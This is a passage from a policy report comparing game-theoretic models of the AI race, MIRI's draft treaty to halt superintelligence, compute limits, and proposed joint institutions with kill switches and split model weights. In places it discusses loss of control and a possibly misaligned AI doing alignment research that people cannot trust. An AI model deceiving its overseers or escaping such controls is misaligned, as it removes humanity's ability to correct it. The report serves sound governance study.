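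In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs a penalty as well as verification, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gets more by racing. The penalty could be as simple as the other side resuming the race, but a potential violator has to expect it to take effect before the violator has won.

Katzke and Futerman concede that caring about survival doesn't by itself stop a state from building superintelligence. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers both outcomes equally fatal, it will build. Verification would reverse that decision if it brought the estimated chance of China building one below 10 percent.

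### Which dilemma states would face

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, derives a simple dividing line. Let W be the value of winning with an aligned superintelligence, D the cost of doom, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get zero. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than zero when

q > W/(W + D)

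If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once q exceeds 10 percent. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. One commenter pointed out that some leaders might value winning very highly, for example because they hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age.

The harm from losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But that harm does affect how much trust a state needs before it holds back. If the payoff for holding back alone in Katzke and Futerman's table were −50 instead of 0, the game would still be a trust dilemma. Each side, however, would need to be 86 percent sure that the other would hold back, up from 11 percent, so verification would have to be much better.

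*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, reaches a similar result. In its model, the first of two countries to develop AGI gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and each loses c if either accelerates. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is less. One of the two countries always builds AGI in this model, so cooperating means slowing down rather than stopping.

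Another version of the model has many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and AI brings ordinary returns until then. Suppose accelerating has a net advantage of 1 if AGI arrives in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, both countries will stay cautious as long as caution earns at least 0.11 more than accelerating in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn at least 1 more. A deal that is stable while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as AGI gets closer. This is a reason to negotiate early and to include stronger penalties for later.

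Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states pause altogether. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and that pausing removes the risk. They measure the cost of catastrophe against a safe victory, which is worth 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give three possibilities:

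- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other kept racing.

When the outcome of a race is harder to predict, rushing improves a state's chances less. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the two dividing lines to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The results change if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both followed the same policy. When the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to take advantage. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". An agreement in this range would have to focus on the follower's incentives, for instance by promising it a share of the benefits.

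Two other models reach more pessimistic results. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Any country that slows down for safety becomes less secure, so all of them do as little alignment work as they can. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so nothing in it can outweigh the fear of falling behind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse, but adding existential risks that accumulate over time can create conditions for cooperation.

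All these disagreements depend heavily on how likely and how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Governments may also differ in these estimates. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk at 20 percent faces a trust dilemma, while one that puts it at 5 percent still wants to cheat. An agreement that includes the second government needs penalties as well as inspections.

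### How much inspection would deter cheating

Analysts have modelled arms inspections as games since the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). One player, the inspector, checks whether the other is keeping its obligations, and that player may try to violate them undetected.

The simplest condition for deterrence needs only three quantities. Let G be what a state gains from undetected cheating, compared with complying. Let L be what it loses if caught, again compared with complying, and let p be the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings

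(1 − p)G − pL

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G/(G + L)

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need better than a 50 percent chance of catching a cheater to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than 90 percent, and if it is 999 times the loss, more than 99.9 percent. As the gain grows relative to the loss, the required chance approaches certainty, which no inspectorate can promise.

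Cheating can be deterred even when the gain is large, if the penalty can grow with it. If a state would gain 1,000 by cheating undetected and lose 1,000 if caught, deterrence still requires only a 50 percent chance of detection. But other states can only punish a violator so much, and one that already had a working superintelligence might escape punishment entirely. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating well within the breakout time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models such a deadline as a "critical time" in an inspection game.

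Detection also has to lead to action. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violator in time, but the other members have only a 50 percent chance of responding, the violator faces a 45 percent chance of punishment. This lower figure has to exceed G/(G + L).

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, an unanswered violation raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain (G) of 0.7. If the other side catches the violation and resumes the race, the payoff is 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss (L) of 1.5. The required chance of detection is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. This is encouragingly low, but at that rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The threshold is also low because the model assumes a modest gain from cheating. If a leader believed that secretly building superintelligence was worth 15 more than complying, the required chance would be 91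 percent.

Better inspections and harsher penalties both have limits, so it may be easier to reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. According to the paper, an agreement based only on verification could be unstable because a state could defect suddenly. Limits that kept each state further from superintelligence would make the same violation less tempting and give the others longer to respond.

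### A deterrent that weakens with time

Even if inspections deter cheating when a pause begins, they may not do so two years later. Gan considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable, but they continue adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but the time available to catch a violation halves over two years. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it started cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

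Inspectors then have to find violations faster, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, so in Gan's main example the agreement ends after 18.9 months, when the cost passes that limit. If responding to a violation took two months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, when too little time would be left for cheating to succeed. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, two years longer than the one in this example.

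The period shrinks in this model because computing power keeps growing. Stopping the growth of chip stocks as well would keep it from shrinking, at least until somebody found ways to do more with the same chips. Requiring both countries to do as much verified safety research as the leader would also help, because it would make cooperation safer and worth more. In Gan's illustration, the agreement would then last 25.5 months.

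Closely matched rivals have a harder time reaching an agreement. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the standard cost the two countries could never agree.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even briefly, is a decisive gain. In the example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first, because it progresses faster once it restarts, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would have little reason to cheat.

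The penalty in the model is that the other country resumes the race. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument because the danger that makes both sides want to avoid a race also makes it less believable that either would restart one as punishment. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the full simulation, in which racing brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume the race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A regime with other penalties, such as sanctions, would depend less on a threat that would be so dangerous to carry out.

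Restraint by one country alone can backfire. In Gan's simulation, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent, because it slows the leader just when AI is most dangerous and lets the follower catch up.

What happens after the first country finishes matters even more. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the global chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger from both projects, for example by defending everyone against the other project. If the slower project continues to its own finish, the chance is 79 percent. A pause that did nothing about the slower project would leave most of the danger in place.

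## Draft treaties that would halt development

A halt has to bind everyone who could build superintelligence, because a slower project can still cause a disaster after a faster one has stopped. The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. It also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

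They estimate that an American halt alone might delay superintelligence by around six months. If China also stopped but everyone else could keep developing it, the next closest builder would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorized development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

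The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission.

The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

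Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips, but would still own them and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could break the ban only very slowly. A thousand H100s would need 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 100,000 would need less than three hours.

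One objection is that a halt gives up the benefits of better AI. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and the like. Aguirre (2025) proposes a looser halt in *Keep the Future Human* and argues that people would lose surprisingly little, because specialized tools can deliver most of what they want from AI. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would put it far below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring.

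Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that humanity could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a disaster caused by haste might be permanent. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but a weak one for people who are already old or ill.

### Two governments with vetoes

The council in charge of the agreement would initially have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, check how their owners use them and update the limits. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but not vote on them.

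An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power more widely. It comes from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Under this draft, a council of 15 states would decide most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's other members would elect ten more. The later design reflects where the chips and developers are, and two governments can change rules faster than fifteen.

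The vetoes also seriously weaken inspections. Members could ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns.

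Some of the powers in the draft could help a repressive government by letting it know where all the large clusters were, see what people trained on them and keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards.

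Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the new surveillance powers are the more immediate danger. The safeguards would be weakest in countries without independent courts. Under Aguirre's scheme, chips would report only how much computing they do and give no access to data or models, but he concedes that within a country it would look a lot like nationalizing computation.

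### How the draft deals with each kind of builder

To stop a leading developer that works openly, the draft relies on national law. Each member would have to ban training that exceeds the treaty's limits and research that the treaty restricts on its territory, so a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek would answer to its own government. This works only if the US and Chinese governments both want it to. Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough for that in mid-2025, and they list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks.

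Several clauses deal with actors who might build in secret. Keeping chips at declared sites would make it harder to assemble a secret stockpile, and inspectors would watch how owners use those chips. Researchers who had worked in restricted fields could expect interviews and checks on where they now work. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and secrecy clauses in employment contracts could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

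The draft relies on denying nonmembers hardware to stop them from building superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making chips. Members could sell chips fairly freely to one another, but equipment sales would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Nonmembers could still rent monitored chips in member countries, which would give them some of the benefits of AI but also a reason not to join.

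Penalties would escalate. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was about to build superintelligence illegally, any member could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, use military force against it, and the other members would have promised not to retaliate.

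This last step doesn't require the council's approval, so a veto could not protect a violator from it. But each state would have to judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough. The council would review the attack afterwards, and if condemnation required unanimity, the United States and China could each block condemnation of their own attacks.

The draft also covers members that leave to build superintelligence. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face an attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently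 disable each other's clusters.

### Whether to ban research too

The most controversial part of the draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which work researchers could continue under supervision and which they would have to stop. Members would have to prevent anyone from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited work.

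The main argument for this is that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, it would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10^21, well below the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could train it in a little over a day.

Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. An approach other than deep learning might need so few chips that a limit on computation would do little to stop it.

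They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and their ban would be hard to apply. Its boundary depends on judgements such as whether a method would "significantly" improve a general-purpose model, which researchers often can't know before they try it. The ban could also prohibit useful safety work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable.

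In the United States, the ban might be unconstitutional. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violated freedom of speech.

Policing the ban might be manageable for the most advanced work. The draft's commentary estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and says many people believe only a few hundred of them are critical. But millions of people know the basics, and a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

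The ban could still be valuable if some people evaded it. If it slowed the fall in required computation from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, ten years of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of about 58 instead of 59,000. Nobody has measured how much a ban would slow progress, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how well proposed AI agreements could work in practice, leaves that question to future research. Without some restriction of this kind, a halt based on counting chips would probably have to cover ever smaller clusters until it reached home computers.

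### What could defeat the agreement

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. They are much less sure about a later one, because over time chips spread to more places, states may build secret data centres, and developers find more efficient methods. They also say a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which is harder and more intrusive.

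The 2025 draft treaty was written on the view that existing models could not clearly do much to help create superintelligence, which was already in doubt by late 2026. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, a treaty signed now would also have to stop existing models from doing AI research. The 2025 design may still be adequate if Kapoor and colleagues are right to doubt that AI can do research on its own.

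A member could also break out quickly, because the draft leaves the world's AI chips intact so that people can keep using current models. A government that seized a declared site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months. That is a thousand times the draft's limit, though nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence. If the members dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. In Gan's model, steady growth in chip stocks made a pause unstable, but the draft does allow the council to limit annual chip production.

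The agreement could also collapse from suspicion alone. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent a covert project backed by a member state. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a rival is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

Other halt proposals set different limits. The forerunner of the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have states ban training above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate it above a lower "Danger Threshold". *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and others, would send all of the most advanced development through one international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button".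 One version would use chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, so the authority could halt large training runs by refusing renewals.

The table gives these limits largely as Koopmanschap and Barten collected them. It lists speeds in operations per second, along with roughly how many H100s it would take to reach them.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
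|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 | 10^21 | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 (1,000 H100s) |

The figure for the Pause Button is the least certain, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. They propose that experts revise the limit regularly and lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation.

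The limits differ largely because they have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, and they set their limit low to allow for better future methods. Aguirre set his above the training compute of any system that existed in March 2025. His limit would prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, while licensing and strict legal liability would deal with AI around human level. He admits that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society unless the cap is quite low.

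At the historical rate of progress, better methods would make up a thousandfold difference in computation in a little over six years. A developer who stayed just under MIRI's limit six years from now could build roughly what Aguirre's limit allowed at the start. The two limits may therefore reflect different safety margins more than different views about which systems are dangerous. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so anyone who sets a limit must decide which is worse, setting it too high or too low.

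Lower limits are also harder to enforce, because more people own enough chips to break them and smaller facilities are harder to find. Aguirre says one advantage of his plan is that it would place requirements on only a few major companies. MIRI's 16-chip rule would affect many universities, since well-funded university laboratories typically have clusters of that size, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

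The proposals also differ in how they count computation. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add up all the computation that contributed to a model, including the training of any larger model that produced its data, so the total for a small model distilled from a large one would include the large one's total. A limit that looks looser can therefore be stricter for some models.

### Getting governments to start

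No government has agreed to anything like these limits, so several proposals begin with easier steps. In Scher and colleagues' illustrative sequence, the United States and China would first promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, and would start tracking chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before the full agreement took effect. The last two stages would be solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

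The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, but completing the sequence takes time, and the case for the draft treaty depends on acting soon. MIRI replies that political will often looks absent until a crisis or a wave of public support suddenly creates it.

Keep the Future Human describes a faster start, in which the US government would ask companies that operate in the country or use American-made chips to stop all training above 10^27 FLOP. It would also warn other governments that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow. An international agreement and an inspection agency would come later. The option to lift the pause reduces the risk of stopping alone, though a rival could still catch up while the US waited.

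A conditional treaty would halt development only once there was evidence that a halt was needed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends such a treaty. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the treaty's members would pause when AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, judged that the risks had become unacceptable. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could all sign, because those that expect no danger would expect never to have to pause.

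Scher and colleagues argue that no reliable method can predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities, so a treaty that requires proof of danger before halting development may halt it too late. The institutes would also have to judge the danger while companies and governments had a great deal of money and power at stake. Officials could easily have disagreed, for example, about whether the Hugging Face incident justified a worldwide pause.

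If members began looking for chips only after the warning, they would lose another four months under MIRI's timetable. A conditional treaty would work better if they located their chips, trained inspectors and agreed on penalties at the outset, so that only the halt had to wait for the warning. The treaty would then cost almost as much to set up as an immediate halt, but companies could keep training models until the warning.

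Under other proposals, middle powers such as France and the United Kingdom would take the lead if the United States and China won't. In one design, all members would share the ability to monitor and halt dangerous projects anywhere, so the treaty would not depend on two governments.

These countries have some leverage. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need. ASML is Dutch, and two of the three memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. If their governments acted together, they could slow the growth of computing power everywhere. But they couldn't take away the chips that American and Chinese companies already have, and South Korea would hesitate to oppose the United States, which helps defend it. A middle-power coalition could make racing harder and have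 a treaty ready to sign, but it could not stop an open leader by itself.

### Postponing the problem or solving it

Stopping development would not by itself make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it only when alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and broadly agree that their methods work. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Scher says in a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that racing ahead of China would give American companies only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

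Whether a halt would help enough depends on what researchers can learn during it. They could study existing models, including ones larger than the new limit allows, and the technical body could permit larger runs for safety evaluations. But they could not test their methods on the much more capable systems those methods would eventually have to control. That may not matter much if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem, but if researchers can solve it only by experimenting with increasingly capable AI, a strict halt would delay the solution too.

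Some AI companies hope to use AI to do most of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust research by a system that might itself be misaligned.

Critics complain that the draft has no real plan for ending the halt. A commenter on *New report*, an online post about the draft, replies that its governing body could decide whether to end the halt once developers present credible evidence of safety, and that any more specific plan would be "pretty fake". The commenter takes more seriously the worry that the world could change a great deal in 30 years. For example, two cautious governments might agree to a pause, but both countries might have reckless governments by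 the time it ends.

The veto makes it hard to loosen the rules, which protects the halt from commercial pressure. It could also prolong the halt after one side was convinced that alignment was solved. If China were convinced and the United States were not, China could keep waiting or withdraw, but withdrawing would mean giving up its large clusters before it could build anything.

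## Institutions that would license or build superintelligence jointly

A halt would eventually end, and someone would then have to decide who may build superintelligence and whether it is safe. Under several proposals, an institution would make those decisions from the start, so development could continue under joint control.

Most of these proposed institutions copy one of three existing organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for nuclear plants and inspects them, but states and companies own the plants. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs accelerators that no small European country could afford alone. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned a global system of communications satellites and gave its members votes in proportion to their use of the system.

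Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an inspectorate for AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a consortium based on Intelsat. The three designs differ on the main practical questions:

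| | Inspectorate | Single laboratory | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model weights? | The companies that train the models | The laboratory | Each founding state holds an encrypted part |
| Who votes? | States agree on standards, and national regulators decide cases | Left open | Member states, in proportion to their shares |
| Who can stop a training run? | The national regulator | The laboratory, with governments stopping large runs elsewhere | A majority of votes, or a founding state with a kill switch |
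| Who benefits? | The companies, plus countries that receive help from the agency | All member states | Investors, plus countries that follow the rules |
| What deters a member from leaving with the technology? | Losing access to advanced chips | Secrecy, isolated computers and export controls | Split weights, kill switches and exclusion from AI trade |

### Licensing national projects

Under Belfield's plan, a developer would notify its national regulator before any training run above about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. As the risks grew, the developer would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators already do. The regulator could refuse permission. Auditors would look for unreported runs in large data centres, and independent testers would examine the model during and after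 training. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries applied them and, in time, send its own inspectors.

Like the IAEA, the agency would have to share the benefits of its technology as well as control the dangers. It could help poorer countries obtain computing power and train staff, which would give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, while the types of nuclear equipment under export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so the threat of losing access would put limited pressure on China.

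Licensing also leaves the technology with whoever built it. A country that left the agency would keep its weights, chips and engineers, and would lose only future supplies. Belfield mentions a stronger option, in which chips would start a large run only after every party had approved it. This would give each party a veto, though only over chips made with this feature. Companies would also have to protect their weights from theft. On a five-level security scale from RAND, no company had reached level three when Belfield wrote in September 2024, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign government.

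Critics of the IAEA comparison say that software is intangible and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield replies that training takes enormous physical resources. A run of 10^29 FLOP, which might be possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. This is a good answer for the largest runs, but weaker if better methods let developers do dangerous work with far fewer chips. As for the disagreement about danger, Belfield expects tests of new models to give governments the evidence they lack.

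Inspection may be harder for the great powers to accept than for anyone else. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that the IAEA's intrusive monitoring applies largely to regional powers. They add that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, whereas explosives are just as useful after inspectors count them. A less intrusive option is for an international body to certify each country's regulator instead of inspecting its projects, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. That would expose fewer secrets, but other countries would have to trust the regulator.

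### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose allowing only one institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to build advanced AI, which would avoid the need to inspect many projects. Its members would ban training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023), which also favours MAGIC, argues that such a cap would let MAGIC's researchers work without being caught in a race.

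The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand them and know their limits. It would build more capable models only after proving the redesigned ones safe, and would stop if it couldn't prove that. Its first products would be specialized scientific tools, perhaps for finding medical treatments. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could benefit.

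Inspection is simpler if only one laboratory may do large training runs, because any large run elsewhere is a violation. Under a licensing system, inspectors who find a large run have to work out whether it was approved and whether the developer is following the conditions of its license. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty.

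The laboratory would be much less open than CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Former staff could not take similar jobs elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946. But Soviet spies still passed on details of the bomb's design. Stolen model weights would give a thief the finished model rather than a design that still had to be built.

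This secrecy conflicts with international membership. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting all countries join the ban while admitting only selected people to the most sensitive research. A government whose scientists were not admitted would have to trust the others about what the laboratory was building. A single institution might also find fewer ways to make AI safe than many competing groups would. As a compromise, Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of up to about ten laboratories, but it would be harder to secure.

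### A consortium with shares

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because its most powerful member, the United States, could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose a joint system largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Imposing an American network on other countries would have undermined that goal.

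The interim agreements took only two years to reach. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. On important decisions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent, so at least some European countries had to agree. The allies accepted American dominance partly because they were promised a renegotiation. From 1973, new rules capped the American share at 40 percent.

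Forethought's AI consortium would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would need the consortium's permission to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside it, and inspectors would have to verify that those models couldn't automate much AI research.

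The United States would own 52 percent of the shares and could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The consent requirement is the stronger constraint on the United States. The other eight founders would own 15 percent between them, so if only founders voted, as might happen at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 voting shares, or 78 percent, which is enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement alone.

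Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. The other founders would then have to rely on physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches for all of them. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the consent of six founders.

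Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so the country that controls the building where they are housed could take it then. Forethought includes the measure only "if technically feasible".

Countries outside the consortium that neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members would get cheap but restricted access to its models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 percent stake. Half of that stake would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If every country qualified and the project earned $1 trillion a year, the stake would pay about $12 per person worldwide, while the American shares would earn about $1,500 per American. For most countries the promise about sovereignty would be worth more than the money, but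 they could do little to enforce it against a consortium that had superintelligence.

Forethought's treaty, like Intelsat's, would be temporary. Members would replace it by 2045 or within five years of achieving AGI, whichever came first. In the 1960s, everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so its allies could expect a better deal if they waited. A lead in superintelligence might grow, and then the United States would have little reason to give up votes later.

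### Letting a minority stop the project

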